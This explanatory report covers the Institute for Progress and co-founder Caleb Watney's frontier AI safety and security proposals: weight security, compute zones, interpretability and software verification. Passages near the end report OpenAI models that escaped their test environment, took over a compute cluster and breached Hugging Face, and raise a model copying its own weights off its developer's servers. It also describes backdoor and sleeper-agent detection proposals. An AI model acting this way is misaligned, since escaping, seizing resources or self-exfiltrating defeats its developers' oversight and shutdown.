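# Caleb Watney and the Institute for Progress on frontier AI safety and security

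## Who Caleb Watney is and why IFP wants to steer AI progress

Caleb Watney is an American policy researcher and the co-founder and co-CEO of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C. IFP works on science funding, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. IFP wants faster AI development and government action on the dangers of frontier models, two aims that many groups in Washington pursue separately. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their dangers include attackers using a model to break into computer networks or design a pathogen, and foreign spies stealing the model itself.

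Watney leads the organization, but other people signed most of its detailed AI proposals. A view in an IFP document may therefore be his, the institution's, or only its author's.

### Career and statements on AI

Watney began as a graduate research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. He then worked on self-driving cars, drones, robotics and AI as a technology policy fellow at the R Street Institute, which also leans toward free markets. He later became director of innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to moderate Democrats. His subjects there included high-skill immigration, basic science funding, research incentives and AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists profile *Caleb Watney*.

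Watney and Alec Stapp launched IFP on January 20, 2022. In *Progress is a policy choice*, Stapp and Watney (2022) gave it the mission of speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future." They looked for topics that were important, neglected and tractable, a test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The three topics that passed were immigration, biosecurity and metascience, the study of how science is organized and funded. AI was not one of them, and Stapp and Watney mentioned it only in passing, as a tool for uncovering the structure of molecules.

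That essay already contains two parts of IFP's later AI position. Stapp and Watney wrote that technology is path-dependent, meaning that early accidents and choices shape what comes later, and that the United States had a moral responsibility to use its influence over the path. They also asked for wastewater surveillance, genetic sequencing that can detect unknown viruses, and spare vaccine-making capacity. IFP's AI writers recommended much the same biological defenses three years later.

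Watney has made few statements of his own on advanced AI, and most of them are spoken. While at R Street, he discussed short- and long-term AI policy and superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people, on *Building Tomorrow*, a podcast of the libertarian Cato Institute. R Street Institute's notice of the appearance, *Caleb Watney appears in Cato’s ‘Building Tomorrow’*, lists the topics but not his conclusions. He later gave an interview about careers to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes high-impact technologies. According to the episode page, *Caleb Watney, Institute for Progress*, he has managed IFP's emerging technology team, along with metascience and immigration. YesPress' *Caleb Watney*, an undated web profile, reports that he has testified to Congress on federal funding for AI research.

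The most recent statement is a March 2026 episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast of the legal publication Lawfare, in which Frazier, Watney and Carson (2026) discussed what government needs for the long run: research funding, public computing infrastructure, immigration, and technical expertise in Congress. According to Lawfare's summary, Watney and Austin Carson of the AI policy group SeedAI explained why these "boring" areas may matter more for how AI turns out than headline-grabbing rules. The summary describes the two men's views together and includes no estimate from either of how dangerous AI is. The focus on these areas fits the rest of Watney's record. His contribution to IFP's 2025 essay collection on AI is a plan for funding laboratories (the X-Labs proposal), and he seems to approach AI as a problem of government competence.

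### The two camps and IFP's funders

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few government limits. The AI safety camp gives priority to preventing severe harm, and some of its members favor licensing or a pause. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that its developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) quotes the warning and adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with it. A backlash began within days. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), who writes with evident sympathy for the safety side, collected more than 10,000 posts and traced much of the campaign to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and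 its political groups. Many commentators with no known industry links also took part. Both camps also spend on elections. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the accelerationists' main campaign fund had started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while safety groups had become major funders.

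One accusation in that backlash was that safety advocates run a paid influence campaign. The accusation bears on IFP because Open Philanthropy, which funds a good deal of AI safety work, is also a large donor to IFP. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.) Its first grant to IFP was $2,215,000 in October 2021, before IFP had opened to the public (Open Philanthropy, *Institute for Progress*, 2021). It then recommended three more grants for general support, totaling $9,341,660 over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The foundation filed all these grants under innovation policy, separate from its program on the risks of advanced AI.

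Other early money came from individual technology founders. As of July 2022, the EA Forum entry *Institute for Progress* listed Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. It also listed $480,000 from the Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried funded. On its *Team* page, IFP thanks the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation, and says it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments.

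That refusal keeps AI developers from paying IFP directly, but IFP's income still depends partly on their fortunes. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money, up to $40 billion a year, depended on two stock market listings. IFP's team page also lists Matt Clancy, who works for Open Philanthropy, as a non-resident senior fellow. The attacks Johnston describes target effective altruism and the model-testing group METR, but a critic could easily extend them to IFP. IFP's closest thing to a reply is its funding policy. It accepts no corporate donors, and its grants are overwhelmingly unrestricted, so donors do not pick its projects.

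### The argument for steering

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress published *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to The Launch Sequence, a collection of project proposals. Tim Fist, who directs IFP's emerging technology policy, wrote it with his colleagues Tao Burga and Tim Hwang. They write as "we at IFP," which makes the essay the fullest statement of the institute's reasoning on AI. They thank Watney for feedback, but the wording is theirs.

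Fist, Burga and Hwang expect some benefits of AI to come late or never because companies build what they can sell. Their examples are software that automatically repeats published studies to see whether the results hold, treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no foreseeable product. They say a discovery can also stall after AI has made it, and they blame slow drug approval, conservation groups that veto clean energy projects, and scientific data kept on government computers where no model can train on it.

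Firms also have too little reason to prevent some harms. A coding agent that raises productivity can also search a power grid's software constantly for weaknesses, and a system that speeds up medicine might help someone engineer a weapon. An AI company takes some care because it would suffer if its model did such damage, but its loss would be tiny compared with the public's. Fist, Burga and Hwang see no law of economics or computer science that makes defense improve as fast as offense. By their 2025 figures, technical research on misuse and on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) made up about 2 percent of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

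So far, this argument would justify a larger research budget or a general slowdown. Path dependence makes it an argument for steering. Many of AI's dangerous abilities also have protective uses. For example, a model that finds a security flaw in a program can help someone attack the program or repair it. Whether anyone gets hurt may depend on which use matures first. That order can be influenced, because AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful and no physical bottleneck slows the work. Releasing a dataset or paying for a missing tool may therefore help the protective use mature first.

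They think the United States has to be the country that does this. American private investment in AI was more than ten times that of any other country, and America and its allies control much of the supply chain. Export controls, the rules on which goods (here mainly AI chips) companies may sell abroad and to whom, can slow China for a while. Fist, Burga and Hwang support them but concede that they cannot preserve the lead forever, so the delay helps only if Washington makes use of it. In 2022, Stapp and Watney cared mostly that technology emerge in a liberal democracy, while the 2025 essay is much more about the order in which technologies emerge.

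This puts IFP at odds with both accelerationists and the safety camp. Fist, Burga and Hwang don't share the accelerationists' trust in the market to decide the order in which technologies are invented. They agree with critics of the safety camp that licensing every model above a certain amount of training computation is brittle, top-down control, but they point out that the danger remains even if the proposed remedy is bad. They also fault safety researchers for putting too little effort into preparing for a world in which dangerous abilities have already spread. They trace their approach to Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who in 2023 proposed defensive acceleration, which means building defensive technology quickly while avoiding centralized control.

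They cite three precedents: the classification of nuclear fission research in 1942; the Human Genome Project, which put gene sequences in the public domain before companies could patent them; and Operation Warp Speed, which produced a COVID vaccine in nine months. These show that Washington can change a technology's course, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so ahead of a threat. When Warp Speed began, the virus was already killing people and its genome was public, so the government knew what it had to defend against.

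### Cybersecurity and biosecurity

How to steer AI progress depends on the field, and Fist, Burga and Hwang work through two cases. They predict that AI will advance first where knowledge converts easily into data a model can process, where a machine can check answers quickly, and where people can use the results right away. Software meets all three conditions. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, found a flaw known only to attackers in the widely used database program SQLite, and the maintainers patched it before anyone exploited it. A patch can go out to millions of machines over the internet. Fist, Burga and Hwang write that speeding up defense "may be sufficient" in fields like this.

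A patch protects only the machines that install it, and the same three authors expect slow government purchasing to delay the repair of old code in critical infrastructure, where a successful attack would do the most harm. An attacker may also be an AI agent. Stan describes an investigation by the nonprofit Redwood Research into a breach of the model repository Hugging Face by what the article's headline calls OpenAI's "rogue agents." Faster patching helps against a model that misbehaves on its own, but it doesn't address the cause of the misbehavior.

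Biology looks worse for the defender. Fist, Burga and Hwang consider a terrorist group that uses an AI design tool to make a deadly, extremely transmissible virus. The defenses include far-UVC, a germicidal light that could disinfect the air in occupied rooms, and vaccine platforms that manufacturers can adapt to a new pathogen. Both are worth speeding up, but they take time to reach people. The fastest vaccine development in history took nine months, and a bad enough virus would spread around the world in far less. They therefore also propose limits on access. They say companies that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order should check the sequences customers request and verify who the customers are.

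The two cases differ in whether protection can spread as fast as the harm. If it can, the right response is to build it and give it to everyone. If it can't, someone has to keep the dangerous ingredient from people who would misuse it until the protection catches up. This is a narrow concession to the safety camp's instinct for restriction, because it restricts a supplier of physical material and not the general-purpose model.

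An AI ability usually appears inside a leading laboratory before it becomes cheap and common, and the essay calls this interval an "adaptation buffer." Early signs that a new model can help with bioweapons could trigger efforts to stockpile protective equipment and roll out wastewater monitoring. Other defenses are better left until later. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been ruinously expensive in 2025, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. For these defenses, the essay recommends measuring progress, fixing the purchasing rules now, and waiting.

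### What IFP adds to differential technology development

The idea of reordering inventions for safety is older than IFP. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Fist, Burga and Hwang draw on the idea but call its original version incomplete, because it covers only the risks of new technology and ignores what people lose while useful inventions wait. They cite global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of feasible medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, that together would save about 3.6 million lives a year but probably won't exist within five years. Since nobody knows how large the new risks from AI will be, they argue, existing problems may turn out to be bigger. They therefore want government to give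 equal priority to speeding up humanitarian and defensive research.

This criticism is fair to Bostrom's starting point but less fair to people who use the idea now. In a June 2024 exchange, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier and Crawford debated steering from the perspectives of two neighboring movements. Collier, the editor of *Asterisk Magazine*, spoke for effective altruism. She already counted the benefits in her example of steering, which was inventing vaccines for neglected tropical diseases instead of tools for making bioweapons.

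By adding a second goal to protection, the amendment also makes projects harder to rank, because some will score high on one goal and badly on the other. The essay presents Evo 2, a biology model from the nonprofit Arc Institute that can spot disease-causing mutations and design simple genomes, as a promising result. But the model belongs to the same broad family as the tools its authors fear in a terrorist's hands. They write that the harm from stalled progress needs to be weighed against the risks, but they offer no rule for doing so.

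### Can government tell in advance what is defensive?

Jason Crawford, the other party to that exchange, founded The Roots of Progress. He belongs to the movement IFP is closest to, progress studies, which looks for the causes of technological and economic progress in order to get more of it. Crawford agrees that society can and should steer progress, but he questions how anyone can know beforehand which technologies will help, which will harm, and which programs will promote which kind. He and Collier both treat this as hard. Crawford complains that he hears far more advocacy in the abstract than analysis of specific fields, and he thinks that without such analysis, the idea of steering turns into calls to slow or halt a whole field.

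Many historical examples support Crawford. Collier recalls that when Bostrom introduced the idea, he thought humanity might need to build AI sooner, as protection against self-replicating nanotechnology. A government that had acted on this would have sped up what many of Bostrom's readers now fear most. Fist, Burga and Hwang give further examples that count against their own position. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann foresaw the automation that semiconductors would bring, but he also predicted cheap nuclear power, which never came. Graphics chips exist because of video games. The transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models, came about because Google wanted better search results.

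Collier answered by listing security protocols for DNA synthesis machines, observatories that detect viruses in wastewater, and germicidal light. The answer is good but limited. Germicidal lamps and wastewater samplers can't be used to start a pandemic, and we can tell they are defensive without making a forecast about AI. The concrete projects in The Launch Sequence do much of what Crawford had asked for a year earlier.

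Steering is harder when an ability helps whoever has it. A program that finds software flaws can be used for defense or attack, and so can many biological design tools. Government cannot pick the safe invention in these cases, but it can try to get the tools to defenders early and help their fixes spread quickly. That is a more modest job than deciding the order of inventions, and it depends on agencies acting fast. IFP's staff have criticized those agencies harshly. They describe waits of up to 20 months for research grants, and Stapp and Watney recall in their founding essay that the government that reached the moon botched simple diagnostic tests in the pandemic. By their own account, then, steering depends on institutions that are not yet fit for it. This makes Watney's "boring" subjects, research funding and state capacity, seem less like a sideline, since the argument for steering fails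 without them.

### The 2025 submission and the AI Action Plan

IFP put its ideas to the Trump administration before *Preparing for Launch* appeared. Early in 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should contain, and the Institute for Progress (2025) replied on March 15 with a 14-page submission. No individual signed it, so it stands as IFP's institutional position. It has six areas:

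- faster construction of AI data centers and their power supply, including "Special Compute Zones" where companies accept security duties in return
- support for American open source AI
- large research projects on making AI reliable and secure
- government capacity to test models for national security risks
- visas and green cards for AI talent
- better export controls and more money to enforce them

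The White House published the plan in July 2025 and grouped its federal actions under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its lead writer, Dean Ball, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that September that he prefers measures the government is unlikely to regret under any forecast to a bet on one vision of the future. His approach resembles IFP's advice on uncertainty. The plan also called for screening nucleic acid orders, which Fist, Burga and Hwang welcomed a few weeks later. None of this shows that IFP caused anything in the plan. Many other groups sent in advice, and IFP's submission said the government could reuse its contents without attribution.

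IFP applied the distinction between offense and defense to open source models when it recommended prizes for their developers and free hosting on public computers. It made an exception for models with "highly offense-favored capabilities in areas like cybersecurity and biotechnology," which it wrote should stay out of adversaries' reach. Five months later, three of its staff used cybersecurity as their example of a field where faster defense might be enough. Both statements can be true if some hacking abilities favor the attacker and others do not. But neither document includes a test that officials could use to decide whether a particular model is safe to publish.

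## Faster data center construction in exchange for protecting model weights

IFP wants to keep models with strongly offensive abilities away from adversaries, which is possible only if developers can keep the models' weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run and alter it. Thieves would want them because, as the research organization RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights*, training a model costs far more than running it. GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million to train, but running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or pieces of words. A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

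Companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but the Institute for Progress thinks these reasons are too weak. *Compute in America*, a series by Tim Fist, Arnab Datta and Brian Potter on building AI data centers in the United States, argues that AI developers underinvest in security because they are racing each other. A company that pays for enough security to stop China's best state hackers risks falling behind rivals that don't. As with other harms from AI, the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for IFP's Launch Sequence, gives the example of a backdoor that a foreign state plants and saves for wartime, which does the company no harm in peacetime. Private companies also generally lack the expertise to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

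IFP wants the government to give AI companies faster access to electricity in exchange for the missing security, because it considers electricity access the most valuable thing the government can offer them. Watney's name is not on any of these proposals. His chapter in rebuilding.tech's *The Techno Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), a collection of policy proposals, is again about funding laboratories, and Fist wrote the chapter on this exchange. But IFP's March 2025 submission to the White House also includes the exchange, so it is the institution's position as well as Fist's.

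### How a Special Compute Zone would work

A Special Compute Zone is an area where the government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on the same task, such as training a model. A 5-gigawatt cluster needs as much power as several large nuclear plants and would be about 50 times the size of the biggest clusters in early 2025. Training doesn't have to happen near a model's users, so the zones could go wherever building is easiest, whether on federal land, beside nuclear plants or retiring coal plants, or above good geothermal resources.

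Faster construction would be a better inducement than cheap power, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. IFP put the capital cost at about $11,250 a year for each Nvidia H100 chip and the chip's electricity cost at about $552. Companies are short of time because a new transmission line takes ten years on average, while the chips last about four and better ones come out every year.

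A federal "czar" would choose the sites and coordinate the agencies. In *Compute in America*, a 2025 talk named after the series, Datta blamed much of the permitting delay on lawsuits and on agencies that spend years making their reviews lawsuit-proof. The Cardinal-Hickory transmission line began its regulatory process in 2014 and had its first approvals by 2020, but litigation delayed completion until 2024. IFP proposes exempting low-impact work, such as design and buying materials, from full environmental review. It also proposes using national security powers to waive some reviews, withhold classified reviews from potential opponents, and, if necessary, override state and local restrictions.

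The government would then help data centers get power. It could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to give them priority for gas turbines and transformers. The same law would allow loans for new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plants.

In return, companies would have to commit to protecting their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP points out that federal money often comes with such conditions. Chipmakers that took subsidies under the CHIPS Act had to show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department can take the money back.

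For the security requirements, IFP would start from existing federal standards:

- the highest level of the Defense Department's certification for contractors (CMMC Level 3)
- the "Optimal" level of the federal cybersecurity agency's zero-trust model, which gives each user only the access a task requires
- the FedRAMP High baseline for cloud services
- standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for secure software development, sensitive unclassified information (SP 800-171) and hardware that protects sensitive data (FIPS 140-3)

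IFP admits that these measures are an incomplete defense against the most sophisticated attackers. It proposes that intelligence and defense agencies could also help directly by attacking the data centers to test their security, screening employees and guarding shipments of equipment.

IFP has worked out the government's side of this bargain in more detail than the companies' side. It cites the statutes that would speed up construction, often down to the section, but the companies' obligations rest on standards that IFP itself considers inadequate. A determined state could still steal the weights of a company that met all of those standards.

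### What SL4 and SL5 demand

RAND's security levels are a more direct attempt to define adequate protection. Each level corresponds to the attackers a system should be able to stop. RAND's study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that RAND identified 38 distinct methods of attack, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in.

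| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable states, in routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

SL4 and SL5 concern the same attackers but different amounts of effort. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an early version of a technical standard for data centers, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

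RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for an SL5 site that runs models but does not train them. The design separates the computers into isolated compartments, connects them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most sensitive parts. Because the site would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergencies and pilot projects, but not for general use.

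IFP's first request, in its March 2025 submission, was for the Defense Department to build and run a pilot cluster at Security Level 4 (SL4), where the military could test security measures while developing its own AI applications. IFP wrote that no AI training data center had reached SL4 but that one probably could within a few years. It gave no cost or deadline for the pilot.

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, wants a national effort to make SL5 possible. The White House would coordinate it over two to three years, in five areas:

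- **Software:** auditing the code that AI companies depend on and rewriting the insecure parts.
- **Hardware:** chips that resist tampering, and a map of where each component comes from.
- **Personnel:** background checks, and limits on what any one insider can do with the weights.
- **Facilities:** small prototypes that run models, followed by full-scale sites that the government would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.
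- **Shared support:** threat intelligence for companies, and quarterly test attacks led by the National Security Agency (NSA), Cyber Command and the CIA.

Nevo recommends developing these tools now and leaving open whether to require them, since having the option doesn't slow AI down. That is sensible, because security takes years to build and a dangerous ability may appear with a single new model. But the tools only help if companies use them, and the race that discourages companies from paying for security today will probably continue after the tools are ready.

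The prototype, at least, looks affordable. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues again ask for a government cluster at SL4 or SL5. They cite RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. In a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy put one year's spending on clusters by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion, about 2,000 times the cost of the larger version. RAND thinks such sites can be built today with proven technology. But these prices are for running models, and training a frontier model at SL5 would presumably need something like Nevo's full-scale sites.

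### Tamper-resistant chips and verification

Network defenses do little once an attacker has physical access to a chip. The chip gives off electromagnetic signals that can reveal what it is processing, and someone with the right equipment can open it. In March 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed a prize for chip and server enclosures that resist or react to tampering without slowing the chips much. It also wanted stronger confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it. The newest Nvidia hardware could do this for one rack of servers, but the technology wasn't yet robust enough for an entire cluster.

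Similar hardware could let a company prove how it uses its chips without revealing its work. *The Launch Sequence* (Institute for Progress, 2025) includes a project on this kind of verification, and the August 2026 report describes several methods. A power meter might distinguish training from ordinary use, because training draws more electricity and does so in large, coordinated peaks. Chips could report securely on the code they run. An inspector could rerun a random sample of the work. A trusted AI system could also examine the data, answer one question and have its memory wiped.

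None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist, Khan and their co-authors propose a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy that would pay for test hardware and prizes. In the most ambitious contest, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters and win money for cheating undetected or for catching cheating.

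The August 2026 Institute for Progress report argues that verification offers another way out of the race. If companies could check on each other, they could all agree to security measures that none of them can take on alone, and the government would not need to offer anything in return. The report also warns that verification equipment may give attackers new ways in, so it proposes keeping the fully verifiable data center separate from the SL5 prototype.

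### Why IFP also supports open models

This protection does not apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights. RAND excludes them because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. IFP still supports most open models. Users can adapt them without sharing confidential data and run them on their own machines, which suits governments and operators of critical infrastructure. These customers tend to stay with their first choice, and IFP wants that choice to be American. In one month of early 2025, Hugging Face users downloaded Meta's open models about 30 million times and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek about 15 million times.

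To win one of the prizes IFP proposes for general-purpose open models, a model would need positive proof that it has no backdoors and "demonstrably low misuse potential" even after release. IFP says in the same submission that there is no reliable way to detect backdoors, so the prize would reward solving an open research problem.

Developers may be able to remove some dangerous abilities from a model before they release it openly. The August 2026 paper cites research in which filtering out a tiny share of the training data left a model weak in a field such as gain-of-function virology (making viruses more dangerous) without harming its other abilities. But nobody has a robust way to stop someone from training the missing knowledge back in. An open model's safety therefore depends partly on how users later modify it.

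Keeping a model closed also works only for a while. The same authors estimate that Chinese and open models trail the frontier by about eight months. They expected that by the end of 2026 Chinese organizations would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities had led the US government to restrict its release. A theft would erase that lead, so good security preserves time to build defenses.

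### Would the exchange work?

The exchange binds only companies that want to build in a zone. Developers can instead build smaller sites, generate their own power or go abroad. Fist concedes in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* that, given enough time, markets will solve many of the energy problems. Datta argued that companies would not put up the capital for new power plants because it would raise their costs too much. The $670 billion suggests that the largest companies can pay a great deal, but they can't get a permit with money alone. The offer is therefore more attractive to companies delayed by the government than to those that already have sites and power.

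A contract limited to the zones would also leave copies of the weights exposed. IFP expects training to move to the zones while the data centers that serve customers stay closer to those customers, and these data centers need their own copies. The commitments IFP wants from the builders, operators and users of the new data centers would therefore have to cover every place where a company keeps its weights.

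The August 2026 Institute for Progress report also changes what developers would give in exchange for faster construction. It proposes special industrial zones in communities that opt in, where developers would get faster permits in return for benefits to the host community, such as direct payments and school funding. Developers would also pay for new power and grid upgrades. Federal agencies would consider security when they select a site, but the zone proposal includes no commitment to protect weights. A separate recommendation on guidelines and a prototype covers weights.

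The likely reason is local opposition. A Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans would oppose an AI data center in their area, and New York had paused permits for the largest ones. In 2025 IFP had favored federal land partly because local control there is limited. Asking for local consent is probably more realistic now, but it means developers' concessions go to their neighbors. The government could also ask developers for security, but this proposal doesn't include that.

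A more basic problem is that IFP blames poor security on a race and then offers those competing in it more computing power. If that brings dangerous abilities sooner, security has to improve faster to keep up. IFP's first reply is that the clusters will be built anyway, perhaps in the Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and investment, and that American intelligence agencies can protect them better in the United States. It later called for baseline security on exports too, for packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of computing power.

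The August 2026 report comes closest to a second reply. It argues that a longer American lead over China would give American companies time to shift computing power from automated AI research to safety and security. In the best case, the report says, the lead could grow from eight months to more than two years with tighter chip controls, protection against theft, and measures against copying a model by training on its answers.

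This is a reasonable answer about China, but the market failure concerns competition between American companies. A national lead doesn't let a company slow down if its main rival is also American and also gets a faster permit. Verified agreements or a security requirement for every frontier developer would do more to address that race than faster construction. Protecting weights also won't preserve the whole lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that know-how for improving AI can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

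### Federal policy and the state of security in 2026

The federal government briefly tried something close to this exchange. In January 2025 President Biden issued an order that opened federal land to AI data centers and set initial security requirements. IFP thought the security requirements were too weak, and objected that the order required clean power and did too little about permits. It asked President Trump for a new order to fix all three problems. According to New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump revoked Biden's order six months after it was issued.

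The July 2025 AI Action Plan supports both AI infrastructure and cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The plan also recommends technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers. But it doesn't make security a condition of faster permits, as IFP had proposed. More than a year later, Fist and colleagues were still asking the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, to write guidelines for protecting weights. They called this request consistent with the plan.

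Developers don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. The speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and perhaps a few were starting on SL4. Nevo complained that summer that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete security commitment for comparable models.

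According to an August 2026 Institute for Progress report, AI companies still can't stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, and no commercial AI data center is close to SL5. The report calls for SL5 guidelines and a secure facility to be ready before a company trains a model that can do AI research on its own, because a foreign state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones.

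The threat now comes from inside AI companies as well as outside. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped their test environment and taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI could shut the models down because their weights were still on its own servers. Fist, Khan and their co-authors worry that a future model might copy its weights to machines its developer doesn't control. They therefore want to use the secure cluster to test new models as well as to keep thieves out.

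## Public safety research and government testing of models

A secure cluster would give officials a safe place to test a model, but they would also need good tests and staff who can run them. IFP wants the government to pay for both. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, which states an institutional position, IFP acknowledges that private companies already spend enormous sums on AI but argues that the kind of research matters as well as the amount. It says companies have made models far more capable without matching gains in reliability, security or interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), because they concentrate on commercial uses.

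In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated spending on technical safety research at $100 million a year, which is probably too low for 2026. In its January 2026 call for new projects, IFP reported that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience," with no split given between the two. If only 1 percent of that went to technical safety research, it would equal two and a half years of spending at the 2025 rate.

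IFP predicts in its submission that more reliable American models would win customers around the world. This weakens its case for public money, because companies would then already have a reason to pay for reliability. The case is stronger for research whose benefits a company can't keep to itself, such as a way to find hidden backdoors in a Chinese model. IFP also wants reliable models so that the military can adopt them faster, which some people in the AI safety camp would consider a drawback.

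### Interpretability and formal verification

IFP's most ambitious research proposal is an interpretability program on the scale of the Human Genome Project. Researchers would systematically map how current models process information to produce particular abilities. IFP hopes this would give developers finer control over models, expose backdoors, and recover insights that models have learned from their data but people have missed. It suggests running the program through defense agencies, which need to trust their own models and understand those of adversaries. The agencies would first write "target product profiles" describing the kind of explanation they want from a model.

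The money would come as prizes and purchase commitments. Tiered prizes would reward new techniques, such as ways to find circuits, which are groups of connected units in a network that together perform a task. In an advance market commitment, the government promises to buy any tool that meets set criteria. It pays nothing if nobody succeeds, so researchers carry the risk and need other funding while they work. IFP names no budget for the program.

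In the same submission, IFP says prizes suit fields where someone can specify a clear goal. The Human Genome Project had one, which was to sequence human DNA. Interpretability has no comparably clear goal, and an explanation of a model can be convincing and still be wrong. Contests with a known answer would help, such as asking teams to find a backdoor that the organizers planted. Evan Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a proposal in IFP's Launch Sequence, takes a similar approach. It would have the Defense Department set attacking teams against defending teams to make American models more reliable.

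IFP also wants the Defense Department, its research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws that ordinary security work finds one at a time. The obstacle has been labor, since engineers needed five years to verify seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). IFP proposed datasets that link old code to specifications and proofs, so that AI could learn to produce them. It also proposed trials in critical infrastructure and methods for verifying existing systems without rebuilding them.

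This is slightly at odds with IFP's advice five months later to wait before verifying all the software in critical infrastructure. The two are consistent if the early money pays for tools and trials, and full deployment waits until it is cheap. AI has since become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so writing the specification may now be the harder part. If the specification for a power grid controller omits a dangerous case, the proof won't cover it.

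### The Great Refactor

*The Great Refactor* (2025), an IFP paper by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes using AI to rewrite widely used open source software in a safer programming language. This would be a cheaper way to remove many software flaws than formal verification, which is the long-term goal.

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write parts of a computer's memory that they shouldn't touch. Attackers use these errors to crash a system or run their own code on it, and the errors account for around 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Heartbleed and WannaCry, which each did billions of dollars of damage, both involved such errors. Rust, a newer language, enforces strict memory rules before a program runs, but translating even a moderately sized program by hand takes several years of work by Rust experts, who are scarce. Bradley and Sastry think AI can now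 do the translating, which leaves human review as the main cost.

They don't expect companies to organize this themselves. Thousands of businesses may depend on a library that a few volunteers maintain, and each would rather someone else paid to fix it. DARPA already funds research on translation tools, and Microsoft translates some of its own code. But an organization is still needed to apply the best tools to shared code and get people to adopt the results.

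The group would be a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit with one technical goal. It would start with libraries that are widely used, underfunded, and tested well enough that a translation can be checked. Promising candidates include code that reads incoming files or handles network connections. AI would translate each library into Rust and improve its structure where appropriate. Automated checks would compare the new version's behavior with the old one's, and security and Rust experts would review it. Staff would then help maintainers and Linux distributions switch.

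Bradley and Sastry want to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 for about $100 million. In their summary, they ask the government for the full amount, but in the detailed plan they ask it for only $50–75 million over five years and expect technology companies to cover 30 to 40 percent of the total.

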